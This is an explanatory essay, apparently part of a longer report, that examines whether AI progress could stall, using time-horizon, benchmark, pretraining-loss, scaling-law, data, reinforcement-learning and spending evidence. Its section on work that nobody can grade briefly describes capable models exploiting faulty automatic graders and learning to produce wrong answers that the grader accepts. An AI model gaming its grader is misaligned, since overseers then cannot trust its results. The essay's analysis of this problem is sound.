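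The causes of the stalls are more informative than the number that ended. Computer buyers still wanted more computation after 2005, and designers had another way to provide it. Most airline passengers chose a cheaper way to cross the Atlantic. A stall in AI would be more likely to last if the people paying for the machines were satisfied with slower or less intelligent ones, or if every alternative method ran into the same obstacle.

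## What measurements of progress show so far

AI progress had not stalled by December 2026, and it had sped up since 2024 on most common measures. These measures track different things, and each can make progress look faster or slower than it is.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve that relates its success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, discusses Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model succeeds about half the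 time at tasks that take a person that long, though it may finish them much faster.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later revision to about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is just over eight times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, so horizons doubled about three times in less than a year. The comparison is rough because METR also added longer tasks to its set.

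The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon might be 17 hours or 92. An error that shifts every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but the doubling time would be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

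The same multiple of human time can also be a bigger step for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a steady rate would seem to advance quickly through the easier range and then slow down, and someone could mistake the slowdown for a stall.

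### An index of many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines the scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A ten-point gain at the low end of the scale is not necessarily the same improvement as a ten-point gain at the high end.

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the ten record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, starting in September 2024. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14.

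Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points on 9 June, and no model had beaten that in Epoch AI's data to mid-August 2026. Two months without a new record is not unusual. OpenAI's o1 held the record for 104 days in the winter of 2024–25, even during the fast period. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken over the top of the index.

The speed-up may not extend to every kind of work. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found it in three of four measures. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which uses a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the acceleration partly reflects what developers chose to train for. The time horizon and the index could then have risen together for the same reason, which would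 make each weaker evidence for the other than it appears.

The speedup may also have been a single step that companies took at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed constant, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies got their gains from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got them later. METR instead attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent research acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli (2026) puts that share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A one-off step would be weaker evidence about the next decade than an acceleration in which AI speeds up its own development.

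### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a measure that AI companies usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the figures, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure for shared safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. The loss for the whole text is the average over all its *N* tokens:

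Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown.

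Larger training runs, more efficient methods or a change in the measurement could each produce such a drop. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a post by a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) faults METR's analysis for leaving out a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime.

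Some evidence supports this explanation. GPT-4.5, a very large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 from April 2026, so part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached before. A backlog of research eventually runs out, whereas AI systems improving the training methods might keep the loss falling quickly. With less than ten months of data since the turn, it is too early to tell which is happening.

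The way OpenAI split text into tokens could also exaggerate the change. Suppose one model reads a passage as 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, and another reads it as 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 0.625. Both have a total loss of 125, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse. OpenAI switched to longer tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. If it did not correct for this, its chart understates the progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small.

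*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, shows Anthropic's loss falling over time, as OpenAI's does.

Loss doesn't measure the gains from what developers do after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models also hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153.

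Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers models whose developers publish the weights. Among models with the same loss, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If pretraining loss stopped falling, progress would therefore probably slow but not stop.

### ARC-AGI-3 and open problems in mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments, and how few actions it needs. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading AI models scored under 1%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

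The same model produced both results, so the 30-point gap between them came entirely from the setup. An earlier run scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the company had changed two settings for that run to match real use better, and that the changes didn't specifically target this test. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the software around it, and better software may let a model use abilities it already had.

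The choice of test matters as much. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra a few months later, and compared them on dozens of tests:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse-engineering software | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
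| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Someone who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that progress had almost stopped. FrontierMath can hardly measure any further improvement, because models already score 98% on it.

Unsolved problems don't run out in this way, and a model can't have seen their answers in its training data. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. For unusually large gaps between primes, the model also improved a part of the bound that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

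AI solved much more famous problems in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, by the researcher Sophie Huiberts, describes two more results that settled what she calls the two big open problems in optimisation. In November 2026, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes that had been open since 1859.

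These results are hard to reconcile with a stall in AI's progress in mathematics. They don't give a rate of progress, because nobody publishes a full list of the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since a computer can often check whether a proof is correct.

### Performance at ordinary work

Models do less well on tasks that can't be graded automatically. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

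In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference could be a serious problem for a system meant to improve itself, because it has to recognise better work to learn from it.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. The index evidently doesn't measure something that matters in this kind of work. METR found a similar gap in programming in March 2026. Maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

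A superintelligence would need to be far better than experts at this work too, so these results show that current models are still some way off. They are not evidence of a stall, because Hong tested all six models at about the same time, and only repeated tests can show whether the gap is closing. The gap would matter more if the index kept rising for several years while grades on real work stayed the same.

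### The wall of late 2024

In late 2024, many people thought progress had already stalled. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines from that time announcing that scaling was dead. Companies reportedly no longer saw enough return from ever larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to confirm the headlines. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

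AI progress was entering its fastest period so far when the headlines announced its end. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, capability on Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast as before. The headlines were partly right about pretraining, because OpenAI's loss record is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5.

Loss began to fall quickly again in 2026, so the flat stretch was also a poor indication of pretraining's limits. If gw is right that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training runs, the loss stayed flat because of trouble inside one company, not because the method had reached a limit. Outsiders could not have seen this from the products on sale.

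Researchers were also slow to confirm the acceleration. METR's original report on time horizons noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence was only six data points. Epoch AI reported evidence of the speed-up in April 2026, a year and a half after it began. The next warning of a wall could still be right, and the expert-systems boom of the 1980s did end in a long slump.

### What a trend can reveal about a stop

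The index would now show a complete stop within a few months. Epoch AI calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting model with 90% probability if the trend continues. If progress had ended with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, at 162.5 points, the bottom of that range would have risen past the record by 24 September, three and a half months later. A slowdown to the earlier rate of 6 points a year would have taken about six months to show.

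Detecting a stop is much easier than telling how long it will last. In the previous section's examples, gains that add up without limit and gains that approach a ceiling were almost identical for the first three years. Nobody knows what index score or loss a superintelligence would have, so an upward trend doesn't show how much more progress is needed.

The time horizon is measured in hours of human work, a familiar unit. The test that Genewein and colleagues propose involves about 300,000 years of expert work, or 600 million hours at 2,000 hours a year. That is 15 million times a 40-hour week, so a time horizon of one such week would have to double about 24 times to reach it. This would take about seven years at 3.6 months per doubling, or 14 years at the older rate of seven months.

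This calculation is a weak basis for a forecast. METR can't time anyone on a task that takes centuries, a large group's project is not one long task, and a horizon requires success only half the time. Still, the calculation shows that the current trend would not have to last long by historical standards. Anyone who expects superintelligence never to arrive has to expect that the trend will break or that it measures the wrong thing.

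Nobody can tell from the trend in capability scores whether something from outside, such as a war or a ban, will break it. Scores could also keep rising until the month when chips or electricity ran short.

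## Whether today's training methods have a ceiling

Progress could also end because training methods stop producing much improvement, even if developers have enough chips and money to keep training larger models. A simple formula describes how returns diminish in pretraining, but most of the proposed ceilings concern factors the formula leaves out.

### The scaling law

When developers train the same kind of network with more and more compute, its pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve. A common scaling law for this curve is

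*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*).

*L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute developers use. The rest of the formula is the reducible loss, where *a* sets its size and *b* sets how quickly it shrinks. Researchers choose the values of *E*, *a* and *b* that best fit a series of small training runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one.

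The exponent *b* is usually small. Suppose it is 0.05, close to what an early study of language models found. To halve the reducible loss, developers have to multiply their compute by a number *k* for which *k*^0.05 = 2. That number is 2²⁰, or about a million. If *E* is 1 and *a* is 2, the loss falls like this:

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| About 10⁶ | 1 | 2 |
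| About 10¹² | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| About 10¹⁸ | 0.25 | 1.25 |

These gains add up to a finite total, and the loss never falls below 1. The result is very sensitive to *b*. If *b* were 0.1, halving the reducible loss would take only 1,024 times the compute.

A millionfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, could take only six years if the money and chips last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and methods become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives roughly 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold.

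The formula describes one method over the range researchers have tested. Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges but have sometimes failed. A better method can also achieve lower error at the same scale.

### What the floor means

*E* is a limit on how well anything can predict the text. If a text reports the result of a fair coin toss, no reader can do better than even odds, so the average loss on that word is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that loss also measures how many bits it takes to store a text using the model's predictions. *E* corresponds to the bits that remain after the model has used every pattern in the text. A fitted *E* may also include loss from patterns that this kind of network can't learn.

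The limit on what a model can learn by predicting human text is above human ability. A physicist writing up an experiment only has to copy the result from the instrument, while a model predicting the next word has to work out the result. Similarly, an author can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, the model has to factor the product, which is far harder than multiplying. A model could therefore keep getting better at predicting human writing long after it had surpassed the writers' abilities.

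Loss is a poor guide to such abilities, though, because it is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires real insight to predict, and a model goes from giving those tokens a 1% chance to predicting them with certainty. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0005. A large gain in ability can therefore barely change the loss, but for the same reason pretraining puts little pressure on the model to learn such things.

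OpenAI's figures show that a small improvement in prediction can accompany a large gain in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's code, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token rose only from 40% to 47% between the two models, although post-training also improved in that time. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 50%.

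Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI's chief scientist lists the "unknown floor" among the problems with using loss as a safety limit. The unknown floor also complicates forecasting. If the scaling exponent *b* were 0.05, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 37 times the effective compute with a floor of 0, about 9,000 times with a floor of 0.5, and 76 billion times with a floor of 0.7.

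### Running out of human text

Pretraining needs text as well as compute. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, and making a model too large for its text wastes compute. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, outperformed larger models that were trained on too little text for their size. If developers increase model size and text in equal proportion, a million times the compute requires about 1,000 times the text, and people don't write new text fast enough to supply that.

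Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Images, audio and video may last longer. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030 because of bottlenecks such as data.

Models can generate unlimited text, but training on it can make them worse, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose one sentence in 100 is about some rare subject, and a model that has learned this proportion writes 100 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the subject, in which case a new model trained only on those sentences would learn nothing about it. If each new model is trained only on the previous one's text, rare material disappears over many generations.

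This happens when developers train on whatever the model produces. They can instead have a model attempt a hard problem 1,000 times, keep the three attempts that pass a check, and train the next model on those. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero improved in a similar way. It searched for better moves than its network first suggested, then trained the network to suggest those moves immediately. Genewein and colleagues also mention simulations and users' millions of conversations with models as sources of new data. They think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

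The mathematical results of 2026, which no model could have copied from human text, support this view for subjects in which a computer can check the answers. Developers have no such check for history or management, so a shortage of good text could matter much more in those subjects.

The supply of text can't be a permanent limit on every method, because people learn from so little of it. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words in 20 years. The text collections that Genewein and colleagues describe reach three trillion tokens, or around 2,000 times as many words. People also learn from seeing and doing, but machines could too.

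### What reinforcement learning adds

Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year the later stages of training have started to use as much compute as general pretraining, and even more. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its successful attempts are made more likely. Critics suspect that such training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

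In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by counting the problems they solved at least once in *k* attempts, a measure called pass@*k*. Models did better after reinforcement learning when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read that model's working on 25 hard problems it had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

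Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

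Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the original model. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from the worked solutions of a stronger one, can go beyond those limits.

The way developers calculate the reward explains part of this. In a common method, the computer takes a group of attempts at one problem and scores each by

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

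If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training favours whatever the successful attempts did. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. This is most likely to happen on the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most.

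However, reinforcement learning can create new abilities by combining old ones. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch on puzzles in which it replaces groups of letters with single letters until one particular letter is left. They knew everything the network had seen and could check every step it took. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems at three levels of difficulty, rewarding only correct final answers. At the two harder levels, the solution was too long to write out one step at a time within the allowed space.

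The researchers also tested two harder levels left out of this training. The original network solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that merged several steps into one. For example, if *ae* becomes *c* and *bc* becomes *a*, then *bae* can become *a* directly. Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, also learned valid shortcuts when trained with the same method on a task that involves simplifying logical circuits.

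Other experiments suggest when reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills in new ways. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that it did so only in models that already had the component skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, models also solved versions with more numbers and with unfamiliar structures. But *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that having every component skill was not enough. Models that never happened to produce a complete solution during training could fail to improve at all, while a modest number of worked examples made large gains possible.

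Cai and colleagues turned this into a training method. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. On average across five models, the method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

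The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Its developers would have to get the first successes from human experts, easier versions of the problem or a very large number of attempts. This difficulty hardly arises in games like Go, because one side always wins when a program plays against itself. That is one reason AlphaGo Zero could start from random play and surpass every human player.

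These experiments all used models far smaller than today's best, so they are better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do than of how far it will go. The proofs of 2026 don't settle the disagreement, because it isn't clear from them which stage of training produced the ability. But they make the pessimistic answer less of an obstacle to superintelligence. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that models gained in pretraining, then pretraining gave them the ability to prove things that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. And developers can still improve pretraining, which would raise the limit.

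### Concepts nobody has had yet

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes a different limit, the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, which already divides the world into concepts such as force and cause. On this view, models can recombine these concepts with superhuman speed and memory but can't form new ones from raw observation.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

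A model trained only on books from Newton's time probably could not work out Einstein's physics, but a person limited to the same books would fail too. Physicists needed telescopes, laboratories and more than two centuries of work to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer test would let the model observe and experiment. AlphaGo Zero learned to judge Go positions without human examples, so neural networks can learn useful patterns that nobody taught them. But it was given rules that define a move and a win, and a model studying nature would have no such rules.

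The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can find arguments that people had not found. They are weaker evidence that AI can form new concepts, because people posed the questions and defined their terms. A definition or theory that an AI system introduced and mathematicians then used to solve other problems would be better evidence. Even that would not show whether AI can do the same in physics or biology, where the concepts have to come from messy data.

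If the barrier is real, machines could get past it by learning from sensors and experiments as well as from text. Genewein and colleagues expect that progress would then be slower, because it would depend partly on the speed of experiments, although large groups of AI systems might still surpass people.

Lerchner himself goes further and argues that only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. This would be a permanent limit only if two claims were true, and nobody has shown either: that no machine could ever have experiences, and that experience does something in forming concepts that no unconscious process could do.

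### Work nobody can grade

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this the evaluation problem, and it gets worse as models improve. People can't easily grade work beyond their own ability, and automatic graders have faults that a capable model can exploit.

Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. On problems that the model gets right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder problems that it gets right once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1% are. Training on those answers would mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. A grader that works well now can therefore become useless as the problems get harder, even if its error rate stays the same.

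Many tasks are much easier to check than to do, so people or simple programs can often grade work they could never have produced. For example, anyone with a calculator can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. The mathematical results of 2026 benefited from this. They show that superhuman work is possible with good feedback, but not what happens when feedback is poor.

Real-world results can also show whether an AI's work is correct, such as whether an engine runs or a forecast comes true. Pretraining works this way, because the next word of a text is the correct answer and nobody has to judge it. But for a medical treatment or a business strategy, the results may take years to arrive and may depend on luck. Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI systems create tests for each other, or setting open-ended goals such as scientific progress. They consider designing a practical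 test of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

An absence of feedback matters less for superintelligence than slow or expensive feedback does. If nobody could tell a good answer from a bad one, nobody could say that human experts were better at the task either. Research strategy and management are more worrying, because people learn them from few examples and unclear results, and a machine might need far more feedback to learn the same thing. Epoch AI found that current models prefer their own work to better work by people, which suggests that they do not yet judge quality well in areas like these.

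### Lambert's case for faster engineering without superintelligence

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, starts from this difference between tasks in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run AI on large numbers of chips. Results there are easy to measure, for example by the number of tokens a chip processes per second or the cost of an answer. He also expects developers to automate much of pretraining research in two or three years, and the cost of running models of a given ability to keep falling quickly.

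Lambert doesn't expect faster engineering to make models "dramatically different in nature". It makes ideas easier to test, so good ideas become more valuable, but it doesn't supply them. He thinks much of the near-term progress will come from using more compute when models run, and he doubts that models are about to become dramatically better at research. He also allows that they may not develop economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

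The proofs of 2026 fit this forecast, since Lambert already expects superhuman mathematics. Similar progress on work that is hard to check would count against it. Larsen and colleagues are more optimistic about current methods, and think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They and Lambert disagree mainly about whether skill at choosing research ideas can come from training on tasks with measurable results.

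Current models also lack some abilities that people have, such as continual learning. Developers normally leave the weights unchanged after training, so a model that works on a project for a month can carry its experience forward only in notes or other stored text. Continual learning would let the model update its weights as it worked, but the same weights store many different things, so new learning can overwrite old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

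Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's basic training methods won't reach human level without additions such as continual learning, a larger working memory and more reliable decision-making. Fixing some faults may require a more radical change. For example, models may invent facts partly because their training text doesn't mark which statements are uncertain. These faults have become less severe with each generation of models, but it is unclear whether that will continue.

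Lambert's forecast covers only the next several years and the current kind of model. If he is right, that is a reason to expect a delay, during which cheaper experiments would help researchers test alternatives.

### From one method to every method

Any of these ceilings could stop progress with today's methods, but progress would stop permanently only if every successor failed too. Genewein and colleagues mention several possible successors, including networks that communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, analogue hardware, and models pretrained by reinforcement learning instead of on text. Nobody knows whether any of them will work, and if they all fail, it may be for different reasons.

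The human brain is evidence against a universal ceiling below human level. People learn from relatively little text, keep learning all their lives, form new concepts and manage with poor feedback. If a training method can't do these things, that limit is specific to the method, since the brain can do them. This doesn't prove that some method can go far beyond people in every field, but none of the proposed ceilings is a reason for every method to stop just above human level.

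The strongest evidence for a universal ceiling would be a mathematical proof that covered every possible way of building an intelligent machine. Van Rooij and colleagues attempted a proof for learning from human behaviour, but it relied on assuming that behaviour could follow almost any pattern. It would also be strong evidence if a faithful emulation of a human brain ran correctly but couldn't think, because that would suggest the brain depends on something the emulation left out.

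Repeated failure would be weaker evidence, but it could add up. Suppose each new approach has a 20% chance of working unless some common obstacle blocks them all, and someone starts out 5% confident that such an obstacle exists. After ten failures, that person should be about 33% confident, and after 20, about 82%. Each approach would need a serious try, and the approaches would have to be very different from each other, because ten failed variations on the same neural network would be little more evidence than one.

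Few such failures are on record so far. Expert systems stalled because people had to write their rules by hand, a problem neural networks avoid by learning from data. If neural networks now stalled for lack of data or feedback, the cause would be different, so the two failures would be little evidence of a common obstacle.

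## Whether computing power, energy and money could run out

Any successor to today's methods will need compute too. At the previous section's rates (1.5-fold a year for chips, 2.5-fold for spending and threefold for methods), effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. These rates can't all last, and spending growth will have to slow first.

### What would remain if spending stopped growing

If all three rates held for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of

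(1.5 × 2.5 × 3)¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰,

or roughly 30 billion. If spending stayed level and the other two rates continued, the factor would be (1.5 × 3)¹⁰, or about 3 million. Genewein and colleagues do a similar sum for running AI systems, using a slightly lower rate of fourfold a year. Work that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

These figures assume that methods would improve just as fast without growing budgets, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many of the improvements in language models and found that most gave small gains that were the same at any scale. Together they improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Two other changes gave gains that increase with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to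 the transformer, which most language models now use. The other was the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Chinchilla popularized.

Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a small training run and 20 times as efficient in a run 1,000 times larger. A developer whose compute stays at the smaller scale will never get the 20-fold gain. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* adds that researchers may need growing compute to discover new methods, though it treats this as a major uncertainty.

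The table shows how much depends on this. The 1.2-fold rate in the third row is only an illustration. The last column gives the share of today's reducible loss that would remain after ten years if the scaling exponent were 0.05, the value used in the previous section's example.

| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and methods | 11.25-fold | 32 billion times | 30% |
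| Chips and methods | 4.5-fold | 3.4 million times | 47% |
| Chips, with methods improving only 1.2-fold a year | 1.8-fold | 360 times | 75% |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 58 times | 82% |

If spending stayed level, developers would have about a ten-thousandth of the effective compute they would otherwise have had, but they would still get about three quarters of the improvement in loss. They would lose far more if methods also stopped improving.

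### How long spending can keep growing

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts US investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of the country's output. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $2.1 trillion in one year and $33 trillion in four, about the size of the whole US economy. The world's output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the spending would exceed it after

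ln(120 / 0.84) / ln 2.5 ≈ 5.4 years,

in the first half of 2032.

Furman's figure includes data centres unrelated to AI and leaves out other countries, but an error of a factor of 2.5 would move the date by only one year.

Growth in spending has to slow well before then, because at its recent rate spending would reach a tenth of world output in under three years. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the data centres now planned in the United States will require about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP, a larger share than went into building the canals, the railways or the electricity network. Yet three more years of 2.5-fold growth would cost about $20 trillion. So even if everything goes to plan, growth in spending will probably fall far below its recent rate before 2030.

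### Electric power

Power is already short in some places. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings ready to take them (quoted in Tunguz, *What if we run out of capacity?*). The International Energy Agency expects the power demand of AI data centres to double by 2030, and Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that electricity grids are a tighter bottleneck than chips.

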